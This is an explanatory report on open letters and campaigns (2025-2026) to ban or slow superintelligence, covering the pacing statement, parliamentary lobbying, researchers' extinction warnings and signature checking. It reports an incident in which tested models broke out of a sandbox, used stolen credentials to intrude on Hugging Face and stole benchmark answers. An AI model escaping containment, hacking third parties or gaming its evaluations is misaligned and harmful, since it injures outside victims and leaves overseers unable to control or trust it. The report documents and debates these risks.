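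*The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signer, makes a better argument for public consent. It argues that superintelligence developed without a global consensus would put everyone at risk without benefiting everyone. This argument would require consent from the whole world, but the institute's evidence at the launch was a poll of Americans, 64% of whom wanted no superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement doesn't specify whether a poll is enough or whether legislatures or voters would have to decide.

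### Who would enforce a prohibition

Ball thought a prohibition would fail without worldwide coordination, because somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. But he thought such coordination would create a global body with almost unchecked power, which would be worse. His main fear was tyranny, ahead of losing the AI race to China.

Alexander replied that people can declare a shared goal before they have a plan for reaching it, and asked why the world body Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, whose supporters had not first defined "child" or "labour". He told Ball that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature", because broad agreement creates the political will for experts to work out the details.

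This is a good defence of publishing a statement, but it doesn't settle whether a workable law exists. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. An inspector can see a child in a factory, and a child labour ban still does some good if one factory breaks it, whereas a single illegal superintelligence could defeat the purpose of the whole prohibition.

Mindplex, an online technology magazine, published a more hostile reply. The writer argued that a Western ban would push research to China, rogue states and criminals, and that the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. He also believes that creating "superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, so he would oppose a ban even if governments could enforce it. His solution assumes that somebody can build a good superintelligence in time, which the signers doubt.

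The worry about rivals deserves more weight. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want both countries to lead a coalition, find the world's AI chips, and inspect how their owners use them. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that it would create some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more.

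Tegmark is more hopeful about China. He says Elon Musk told him about a 2023 meeting at which Musk warned senior Chinese officials that a Chinese superintelligence would run the country instead of the Communist Party. The officials apparently looked dismayed, and China issued its first AI rules within a month. The story is second-hand, and the timing of the rules is weak evidence that the warning prompted them, since officials rarely write regulations in a month.

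Ball would rather regulate the points where AI meets the physical world, for example by making companies that synthesise DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. He expects broader safety standards to develop over a decade or more, as companies learn from experience and courts make them pay for harm. He conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases. If a company's model helped cause a pandemic with $100 trillion in damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover very little. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were extinct.

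Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated, while Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Shapira concluded that their policies simply follow from these estimates. The estimates explain why Ball is willing to wait for experience and Tegmark is not. But Ball's fear of an enforcer with too much power doesn't depend on his low estimate, and the MIRI researchers, who are about as worried as Tegmark, list a similar danger among the drawbacks of their own plan.

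### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, started contacting British parliamentarians without introductions in December 2024, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation. Its staff approached lawmakers one at a time, briefed each on extinction risk, and then asked them to publicly support binding regulation. The group also gave the public an easy way to write to their representatives.

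More than 100 UK parliamentarians had signed up by December 2025, Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*. They came from several parties and included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. ControlAI now claims in *Superintelligent AI* to have more than 125 British supporters, a little under a tenth of the two houses, and over 30 in Canada.

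These lawmakers agreed to less than ControlAI wants. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but asks the government only to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A member who wanted only compulsory testing could sign it. ControlAI's website lists the same people as supporters of its superintelligence campaign, under a heading that proposes to prohibit the technology. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which differs from the Future of Life Institute's definition.

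Some supporters do want a ban. Browne, who also signed the October statement, argued for one in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He recalled that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that the danger was negligible and went ahead. AI scientists, he argued, have reached the opposite conclusion, because they see no way to control a system smarter than people. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because the physicists had equations for the process they feared, while AI scientists have only arguments, which some of their colleagues reject.

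Browne proposed that Britain first ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states. A British law would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but would not apply to OpenAI's laboratories in California. Another supporter, who has introduced a bill to block superintelligence, wrote in PoliticsHome that Britain should raise the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

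The government first answered that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. ControlAI had parliamentary lawyers prepare a full bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. The appointment gave AI more prominence but did not commit the government to the regulation the parliamentarians had requested.

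### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a list of shared principles. They arrived without knowing who else was coming. The group included both conservative academics and trade unionists, according to a report from The Verge that appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute released the principles on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

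One of its 33 principles repeats the October demand but requires scientific consensus only that development "can be done" safely, not that it "will be done" safely. This is easier to satisfy, since scientists could agree that a safe method exists without trusting any company to use it. Other principles require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that allow AI to copy itself, resist shutdown or improve itself autonomously. The ban on autonomous self-improvement could affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because they were already trying to automate AI research.

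The declaration's central idea is a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs and positions of authority. It treats a chatbot replacing a child's friends and a machine replacing a government as parts of the same process. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but its preamble says that an influential fringe wants to replace humanity itself.

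The provisions on children would forbid companies from exploiting a child's emotional attachment to AI and require them to test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts. The signers want decisions about how AI transforms work to have democratic support. They also oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and undue company influence over the rules. One principle proposes criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

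The connection between these problems is partly rhetorical. A rule against manipulative chatbots, for example, would protect children without making superintelligence any less likely. Concentrated power is a more substantial link. If a few companies owned systems that could do nearly every job, they would depend much less on workers and customers, and governments would find it harder to restrain those companies, even if the systems stayed under human control.

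This broader case attracted organisations that had taken little part in the earlier warnings. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker, who had dismissed the fear of extinction in 2023, also signed, and could support most of the declaration without changing that view.

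The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, attached its own statement, which supported the "spirit" of the principles but added eight requests on matters such as collective bargaining, copyright and workers' civil rights. It also wanted people to recognise AI's limitations and reject the idea that adopting AI is inevitable, a very different concern from the fear that AI will soon outperform everyone.

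By late 2026 the declaration had 908 individual signers and the backing of 313 organisations. Suleyman signed it while leading Microsoft's effort to build superintelligence. In the version dated to the New Orleans meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signers agree only with "the spirit of the following principles", so a signature does not necessarily mean support for a prohibition.

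## AI company employees ask for a way to slow down, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the companies trying to build superintelligence published the pacing statement, which asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development in case the world ever needed it. Most of the people who had called for a prohibition on superintelligence did not work for these companies. In the four months before the statement, much of the alarming news had come from the companies themselves.

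### The disclosures of spring and summer

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, so the figure does not mean Claude was doing 80% of the work of improving itself.

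On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the breach mentioned earlier, which *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes in detail. The company had been testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a cybersecurity benchmark. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment that is meant to be sealed off. The models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to steal the answers to the benchmark.

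Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. OpenAI's delay is at least as worrying as the escape, because a company that doesn't know what its models are doing can't decide to stop them. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

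The breach gave the statement its urgency, but the idea was older, since Anthropic had asked for a way to pause seven weeks before.

### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* is half a page long and starts from the possibility that companies will soon automate AI research. Its signers say it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may then need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

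The employees ask only for preparation, so a person can support the request while doubting that anyone will ever need the tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, or specify when a slowdown should begin, how long it should last or who should order it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the groundwork has to come first because there will be no time for it in an emergency. Without it, in his view, governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much cruder methods.

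At least one prominent critic of the earlier statements, Dean Ball, signed this modest request. He had called the superintelligence statement counterproductive and silly, and had since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI might be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it would be negligent. His position is consistent, since his main complaint in 2025 was about a ban on something nobody could define, and the pacing statement contains no ban. But his earlier fear of a global body with almost unchecked power also applies to whoever would control tools that could slow every AI company in the world, and the statement does not address that concern.

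The signers disagree about whether the tools should be used. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on misalignment (when a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended), thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed a stop and promised to fight a never-ending pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

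A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes gave one reason for wanting more time. He wrote that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Automated research makes this problem worse because a misaligned system that designs its successor may pass on the fault, and people have less time to find it before the next generation arrives. David Krueger, who had proposed the format of the 2023 extinction statement, called it "insane" to hand over control of AI research to a system that is not clearly aligned.

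### What the tools might be

The signers did not define "technical and governance tools", and proposals for them vary a good deal. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to start by telling the public and policymakers more about their training, internal use of AI, rate of progress and safeguards. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Tim Fist, a policy analyst, suggested building up expertise and monitoring inside government and enforcing chip export controls more strictly.

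Some of the technical work had already begun. Researchers at MIRI found that a model's calculations can be reproduced bit for bit if its operator reports enough information about how it ran. In principle, a company could declare what its chips were doing, and an inspector could check the declaration by repeating a small random sample of the work and comparing the results. This could expose a false declaration, but it could not reveal undeclared chips.

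Company heads mostly proposed reviewing models before release instead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A review before launch would come too late for automated AI research, which happens inside a company, and Tegmark's proposal to approve AI as the FDA approves drugs has the same problem. Such a review also wouldn't cover the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. An agency would also have to inspect what companies do with their models internally.

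### The companies' endorsements

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, and Anthropic linked it to the company's June research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was more tentative, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI had used almost the same phrase before the pause letter three years earlier, and it still had not specified what that point would be.

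Sam Altman's tone had changed considerably since his Senate testimony of May 2025. He told a podcast that the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", Semafor reported. He thought companies might have to control the pace so that society had time to "harden" itself against each new level of capability. If a model can find flaws in most software, for instance, the software's owners need time to fix them before attackers get similar models. The statement is mainly about developers losing control of their systems, but Altman's worry about unprepared victims would apply even if developers had perfect control.

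On 29 July Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with the White House, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported a weaker position, that he wanted the government to have the tools to do so and the option of using them. OpenAI promised in a policy plan to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if progress slowed as a result.

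The companies' support makes the request easier for a government to grant, since it would not have to fight the firms it would regulate. It also makes the signatures slightly weaker evidence of what employees believe, because the signers at OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with management and did not take the risk of contradicting their employer. The signatures from Google and Meta are stronger evidence, especially those from Meta, whose chief executive publicly took the opposite view on the same day.

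### Mowshowitz and Soares on the wording

Mowshowitz called the statement the most important open letter in years. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was decent "by the standards of 2024" and went through it clause by clause to show where it understated the danger. Mowshowitz published the criticism with his own replies.

| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future "is not guaranteed" | Experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90% | Agrees that this is the softest sentence and wishes it were stronger |
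| "To realize AI's potential" | AI could also wipe people out, which would be easier to achieve than its benefits | Too harsh, though "potential upside" would have been better |
| "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Neither can hold a machine that keeps improving itself | Both are necessary, and nobody need think them sufficient |
| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that somebody has the situation under control | A way of presenting the request to the White House as a continuation of its own policy |
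| "pace" | A weasel word | A good choice, because it separates the idea from a pause or a shutdown |

Soares compared the first sentence to engineers opening a joint statement about a dangerous bridge by writing that it could help create much better commutes. He argued that this would look absurd if some of them gave the bridge a 2–20% chance of collapse and the rest more than 90%, odds at which the authorities would close it at once. He proposed replacing the sentence about buying time with a plainer one saying that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", and pointed out that the words "may need" already covered anyone who was unsure.

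Mowshowitz also preferred that version, and supported the published one only because he believed the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. He is probably right, given that people like viemccoy signed because the text did not ask for a stop. The drafters may not have had to avoid the word "extinction", since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a sentence containing it in 2023. But that sentence did not ask for any specific action, and people are more careful about what they sign when a government might act on it.

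Both want to prevent the same disaster, but they disagree about how a government will respond to soft language. Officials who read about "emerging risks" and "security measures" may fund some cybersecurity research and believe they have granted the request. If so, Soares's warning will have been justified, however many people signed. But a blunter text with fifty signatures would have been easy to ignore, and MIRI had been publishing blunt texts for years.

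### Objections from outside

The economist Christian Catalini, one of the critics quoted by The Next Web, asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. That would be a serious objection to an American slowdown, but the signers asked for an international effort because they expected nobody to slow down alone. It is still unclear whether China would agree to one and whether anyone could check that it complied. The statement offers no evidence that China would agree. The signers also had to persuade their own government, because the Trump administration had argued that international AI rules would handicap the United States.

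Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the signers could not stop their companies, but Amodei could at least slow his own. The signers answer, as executives usually do, that no company can end the race alone. Other critics repeated the charge of regulatory capture, which is hard to assess because the statement proposes no rule that would burden smaller rivals. Whether the charge is fair will depend on how the tools are designed.

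One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the signers had picked the right target. He argued that employees have real power over their managers, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they got the board to bring Altman back. He thought they have much less power over a government that dislikes ceding control to international bodies, especially over a military technology, and he compared the signers to the physicists who petitioned against the atomic bomb. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such statements extremely useful because they give officials political cover to act. The two comments are compatible, since cover helps only officials who already want to act.

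*Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Thayer, 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, proposed shifting AI away from self-improvement and towards curing cancer. Many signers could accept a large part of this, since they want to pace automated AI development, not medical research. Mowshowitz also warned against interfering with drug discovery. The proposal is closer in practice to the signers' request than its title suggests, because companies that gave up self-improvement would lose ground to any rival that secretly continued, so they would need a way to check on each other, which is one of the tools the signers asked for. The two kinds of work are also hard to separate completely, since a model may get better at biology because its developers have made it better at reasoning in general.

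### The open-weights letter

Four days before the pacing statement, a group of companies led by Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter with a very different emphasis. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without its developer's permission. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies and organisations among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI signed later. Willison thinks the letter was meant to discourage the US government from restricting open-weight models in the name of safety. The government had recently shown that it would intervene. Anthropic had suspended two of its closed models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

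The companies argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders cannot see when they fail or are misused, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also repeated the argument in Mozilla's 2023 statement that public scrutiny makes AI safer. The Hugging Face breach supports the point about closed models, since the models were under OpenAI's control and the victim noticed the problem before OpenAI did. It gives weaker support to the argument about scrutiny. If OpenAI had published the weights of its prototype, researchers could have examined it, but anyone else could have used it to attack another company's systems.

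The letter also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published a reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He feared that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than America's and that people would misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also had a commercial reason, because rivals who distil Claude get some of its abilities without paying for the research. In the *Fortune* article *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked whether the companies' support for Chinese open models was genuine.

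OpenAI could consistently sign both texts, as it in effect did, because one concerns who may have a model and the other concerns how fast companies build the next one. But open weights make a slowdown harder. In a hypothetical case where the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one and the frontier companies stop for a year, open developers catch up after six months. Anyone with enough chips can then continue the research the companies have stopped. A slowdown longer than the gap therefore has to include open developers, many of whom are Chinese. Distillation can shorten the gap, but it is less useful for taking the lead because a leader has no better model to copy.

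On the day the pacing statement came out, Mark Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and expressed surprise that the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. He wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to protect against a handful of companies and governments controlling AI. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the pacing statement. Zhao wrote that frontier companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring unprecedented risks.

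Zuckerberg's proposal is a reasonable answer to the concentration of power, which many signatories of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* also feared, but it does not address the fear of losing control. If developers do not know how to make a superintelligence reliable, giving everyone a copy spreads the same fault more widely. His argument holds only if control is not a serious problem, and his complaint about the tone of the debate doesn't establish that.

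### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers used more sensible-sounding words with the press than in private.

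Within three days, several current and former employees of the same companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine of these warnings, including his.

| Researcher | Employer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, head of alignment science | Puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and admits there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
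| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Calls Coxon's view common among her peers |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Has no probability for literal extinction, but finds the pace "frankly terrifying" |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | Would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind until June 2026 | Agrees that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

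The replies support Coxon's account of what researchers fear more than they support his date for it. Hubinger was talking about ten years, not the three or four that remained of the decade, and he believed that Anthropic was trying its best. The nine people are also a small, self-selected group, since colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to join the thread. Wang's remark about her peers is therefore more informative than the number of replies, though it is still one person's impression.

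Even so, several of these people wrote about extinction much more plainly than the pacing statement had six weeks earlier. This is some evidence for Soares's complaint that the statement was softer than what its potential signers believed. It does not prove that a stronger text would have attracted as many names, because a person writing for themselves doesn't have to agree on the wording with a thousand colleagues.

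Zeteo asked what had taken them all so long. If they had kept quiet because they thought others disagreed, their sudden agreement is what one would expect once somebody spoke up. Coxon's resignation seems to have been the trigger, though, since they were replying to him and not to the July statement. Wolfe had already signed that statement and wrote at the time that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

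Paul Christiano's warning carried more weight because he had changed his mind. He had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, and had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". "Most people could ..." he wrote. Readers could learn more about recent events from his warning than from Yudkowsky's, which had been the same for twenty years, because a relative optimist who becomes alarmed has presumably seen something he did not expect.

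Christiano announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team. He and Coxon shared much of the same fear but drew opposite conclusions about where to work. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate". None of these figures comes from a calculation that others could check, so the agreement between Hinton and Hubinger is a shared judgement rather than two independent measurements.

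### The mathematicians' letter

In September a group that did not sell AI offered to vouch for part of these warnings, which critics had often dismissed as hype from people who did. Early that month OpenAI announced that AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down, so that an infinitesimally small part of the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. The AI found a case in which they do. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced solutions to several closely related problems 12 hours earlier, also with help from AI. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

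Mathematicians responded with two separate texts. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It gathered more than 7,000 signatures in a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Howlett explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the "misalignment" in the title is between the technology industry and mathematics, so this was a protest about the future of the discipline, not a warning of extinction.

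On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sent its president the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation, and added, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter but could not sign because he had collaborated with the industry.

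Ben Green, a number theorist at Oxford, explained the letter's purpose in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). He addressed the common question of whether the warnings are just hype or a way for companies to protect their interests, replying that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing, perhaps better than other scientists can. According to the letter, the leading models had gone in three months from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

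*Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), a Ukrainian summary, contains the rest of the argument. The signers thought AI had already reached the level of leading mathematicians in many areas and might well surpass people soon. They expected similarly rapid progress in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They thought it would be too late to respond if the public recognised the danger only once everyone could see the consequences.

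Mathematicians are excellent judges of the first step, because they know how hard the problems were and a company's marketing department cannot fake a correct proof. The step from mathematics to other fields is weaker. A computer can check a proof within minutes, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training AI by trial and error, whereas someone who designs a pathogen has to test it in a laboratory. Cyberattacks are closer to mathematics, because a program can quickly check whether an attack has worked, and the events of July had already shown what AI could do in that field. Mathematicians also can't tell from the speed of AI's improvement whether people can control it. The letter is therefore strong independent support for what the employees said about speed, but much weaker support for any particular probability of extinction.

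The signers asked the Royal Society to publicly declare the situation an emergency and to use its authority to tell the government and the media so. They did not propose regulation or a moratorium. The Royal Society could grant their request without anyone else's cooperation, unlike the request in the pacing statement. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). About 500 more mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter.

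Some mathematicians did more than sign. Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, and in September he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than better theory, especially in the short term, but thinks that everyone who can help should. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explains why he joined the institute's advisory panel. He had always worried more about climate change than about AI, and he accepted because he did not know how worried about AI he ought to be. His reason is more modest than the ones most signers give, and undecided readers may find it easier to share.

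On 29 October about 300 people attended a conference called Mathematics in the Age of AI at the Royal Society's London headquarters, and another 700 took part online. Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened it to find a "constructive path" forward, and the programme included talks on recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, found it unclear whether the 42 signers had this response in mind. A conference could help mathematicians decide what to do about their own subject, but the letter had asked the society to warn the government and the press.

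## Who signed and how signatures were checked

The mathematicians' letter was easy to assess because its 42 signers came from a single profession outside the AI industry. The four main statements have many more signers, from more mixed backgrounds.

| Statement | Who could sign | Known about the signers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Anyone | About 1,100 on the first day of press coverage, many of them researchers or people in industry | What most of the 31,810 signers do |
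| Extinction statement | AI scientists and other notable figures | More than 350 at launch, and over 100 professors of AI by one count | How many worked for AI companies |
| Superintelligence statement | Anyone | More than 850 public figures at launch | How many of the 134,015 signers are AI researchers |
| Pacing statement | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 at launch, 93% of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | How many do AI research |

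The pause letter has two groups of signers. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication. Everyone else signed online. The names listed when the press first reported the letter make up about 3% of the present total, so an average over all 31,810 signers would reveal little about the experts who made the letter news. The problem is worse for the superintelligence statement, whose 850 public figures make up less than 1% of the list. A computer scientist who signed it a month later is hard to pick out from more than 130,000 other people.

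The Center for AI Safety divided its signers into AI scientists and other notable figures, but the first group mixes professors with company staff, and some people were both. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, was an emeritus professor in Toronto who had worked for Google until the month the statement was published. The share of signers from industry therefore depends on how one counts people like him.

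The heads of three frontier AI companies had signed the earlier extinction statement. The Next Web overlooked this when it wrote that the pacing statement differed from earlier letters because its signers were the engineers and executives closest to the technology, not outside critics. Some employees who signed the pacing statement also weren't close to the technology. The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that a GitHub user made on launch day lists a recruiter, several people in sales and a content producer. Many signers gave no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which OpenAI and Anthropic use for both engineers and researchers, so it's impossible to count the researchers from the list alone.

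Mowshowitz noticed that the pacing statement had signers from every big American developer except xAI, by then part of SpaceX. By 2 August, according to Willison, the list also included Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

### Checking the names

When the pause letter came out, anyone could enter a name in a form on the institute's website, and the name could appear on the list before staff had confirmed it with that person. The early list included Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, none of whom had signed. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

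The Future of Life Institute removed the false names it found. It kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its vetting caught up, and told readers that it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. Focusing on prominent names was sensible, because a false signature in Xi Jinping's name does far more damage than one in the name of an unknown software developer, but the checks came too late to prevent the bad press.

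The vetting may also explain why the reported signature counts differ. Struckman and Kupiec wrote, less than two months after the letter, that it had over 50,000 signatures, but the institute reported only 27,565 in early May and lists 31,810 today. The higher figure probably included names that nobody had checked. If so, more than a third of the submissions never reached the public list. Some would have been jokes or duplicates, and others real people whom the staff could not confirm or never got round to checking.

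The Center for AI Safety had an easier job two months later because it wanted signatures from a few hundred specialists and notable people, not the general public. It checked names before publishing them, though it is unclear how it confirmed each person's identity. This avoided an embarrassment like the one in March but delayed the addition of new names. One supporter complained that none had appeared since at least the day before the announcement, so people who had just agreed to sign could not find their names on the list. Someone had already told this supporter that the signers were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy.

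In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to open signing on a larger scale. The 134,015 signatories were too many to telephone, and an automatic check can at best confirm that an email address works. A person could sign twice by using two addresses, or by signing both Ekō's parallel petition and the institute's own form. Duplicates hardly matter for most purposes, because 120,000 signatures would impress a politician about as much as 134,000. Even without duplicates, the total couldn't be used to estimate how many people support a prohibition, because the signatories selected themselves.

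For the pacing statement, the organisers had to confirm that each signer worked for an AI company, but many signers did not want their employer or the public to know their names. Organisers can meet both aims by learning each signer's name and publishing only the employer. Google and OpenAI workers who opposed the Pentagon's demands on AI companies had recently used such an arrangement. Their letter stated that signatures were verified and that signers could remain anonymous, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and more than 160 people from Google signed it. People usually prove where they work by sending a message from a work account, but someone who fears their employer may not want to do that.

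Readers have to trust the organisers about the 267 launch-day signers listed with an employer but no name. The named signers are easier to check, since colleagues would soon notice a stranger on the list, although several appear under a single name. One of these, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", said they had signed under their real name but the organisers decided the pseudonym was "cooler". This is mildly reassuring, because it means the organisers knew who the person was.

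### What early signers thought of the pause letter

Verifying a signature doesn't establish whether the signer agreed with the text. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked the pause letter's earliest signers why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because colleagues were more likely to answer. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part, 21 in interviews and the rest by answering written questions. The participants worked on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

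Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some liked the idea, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". More than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli did not believe anybody who signed had expected one. A large majority also did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears.

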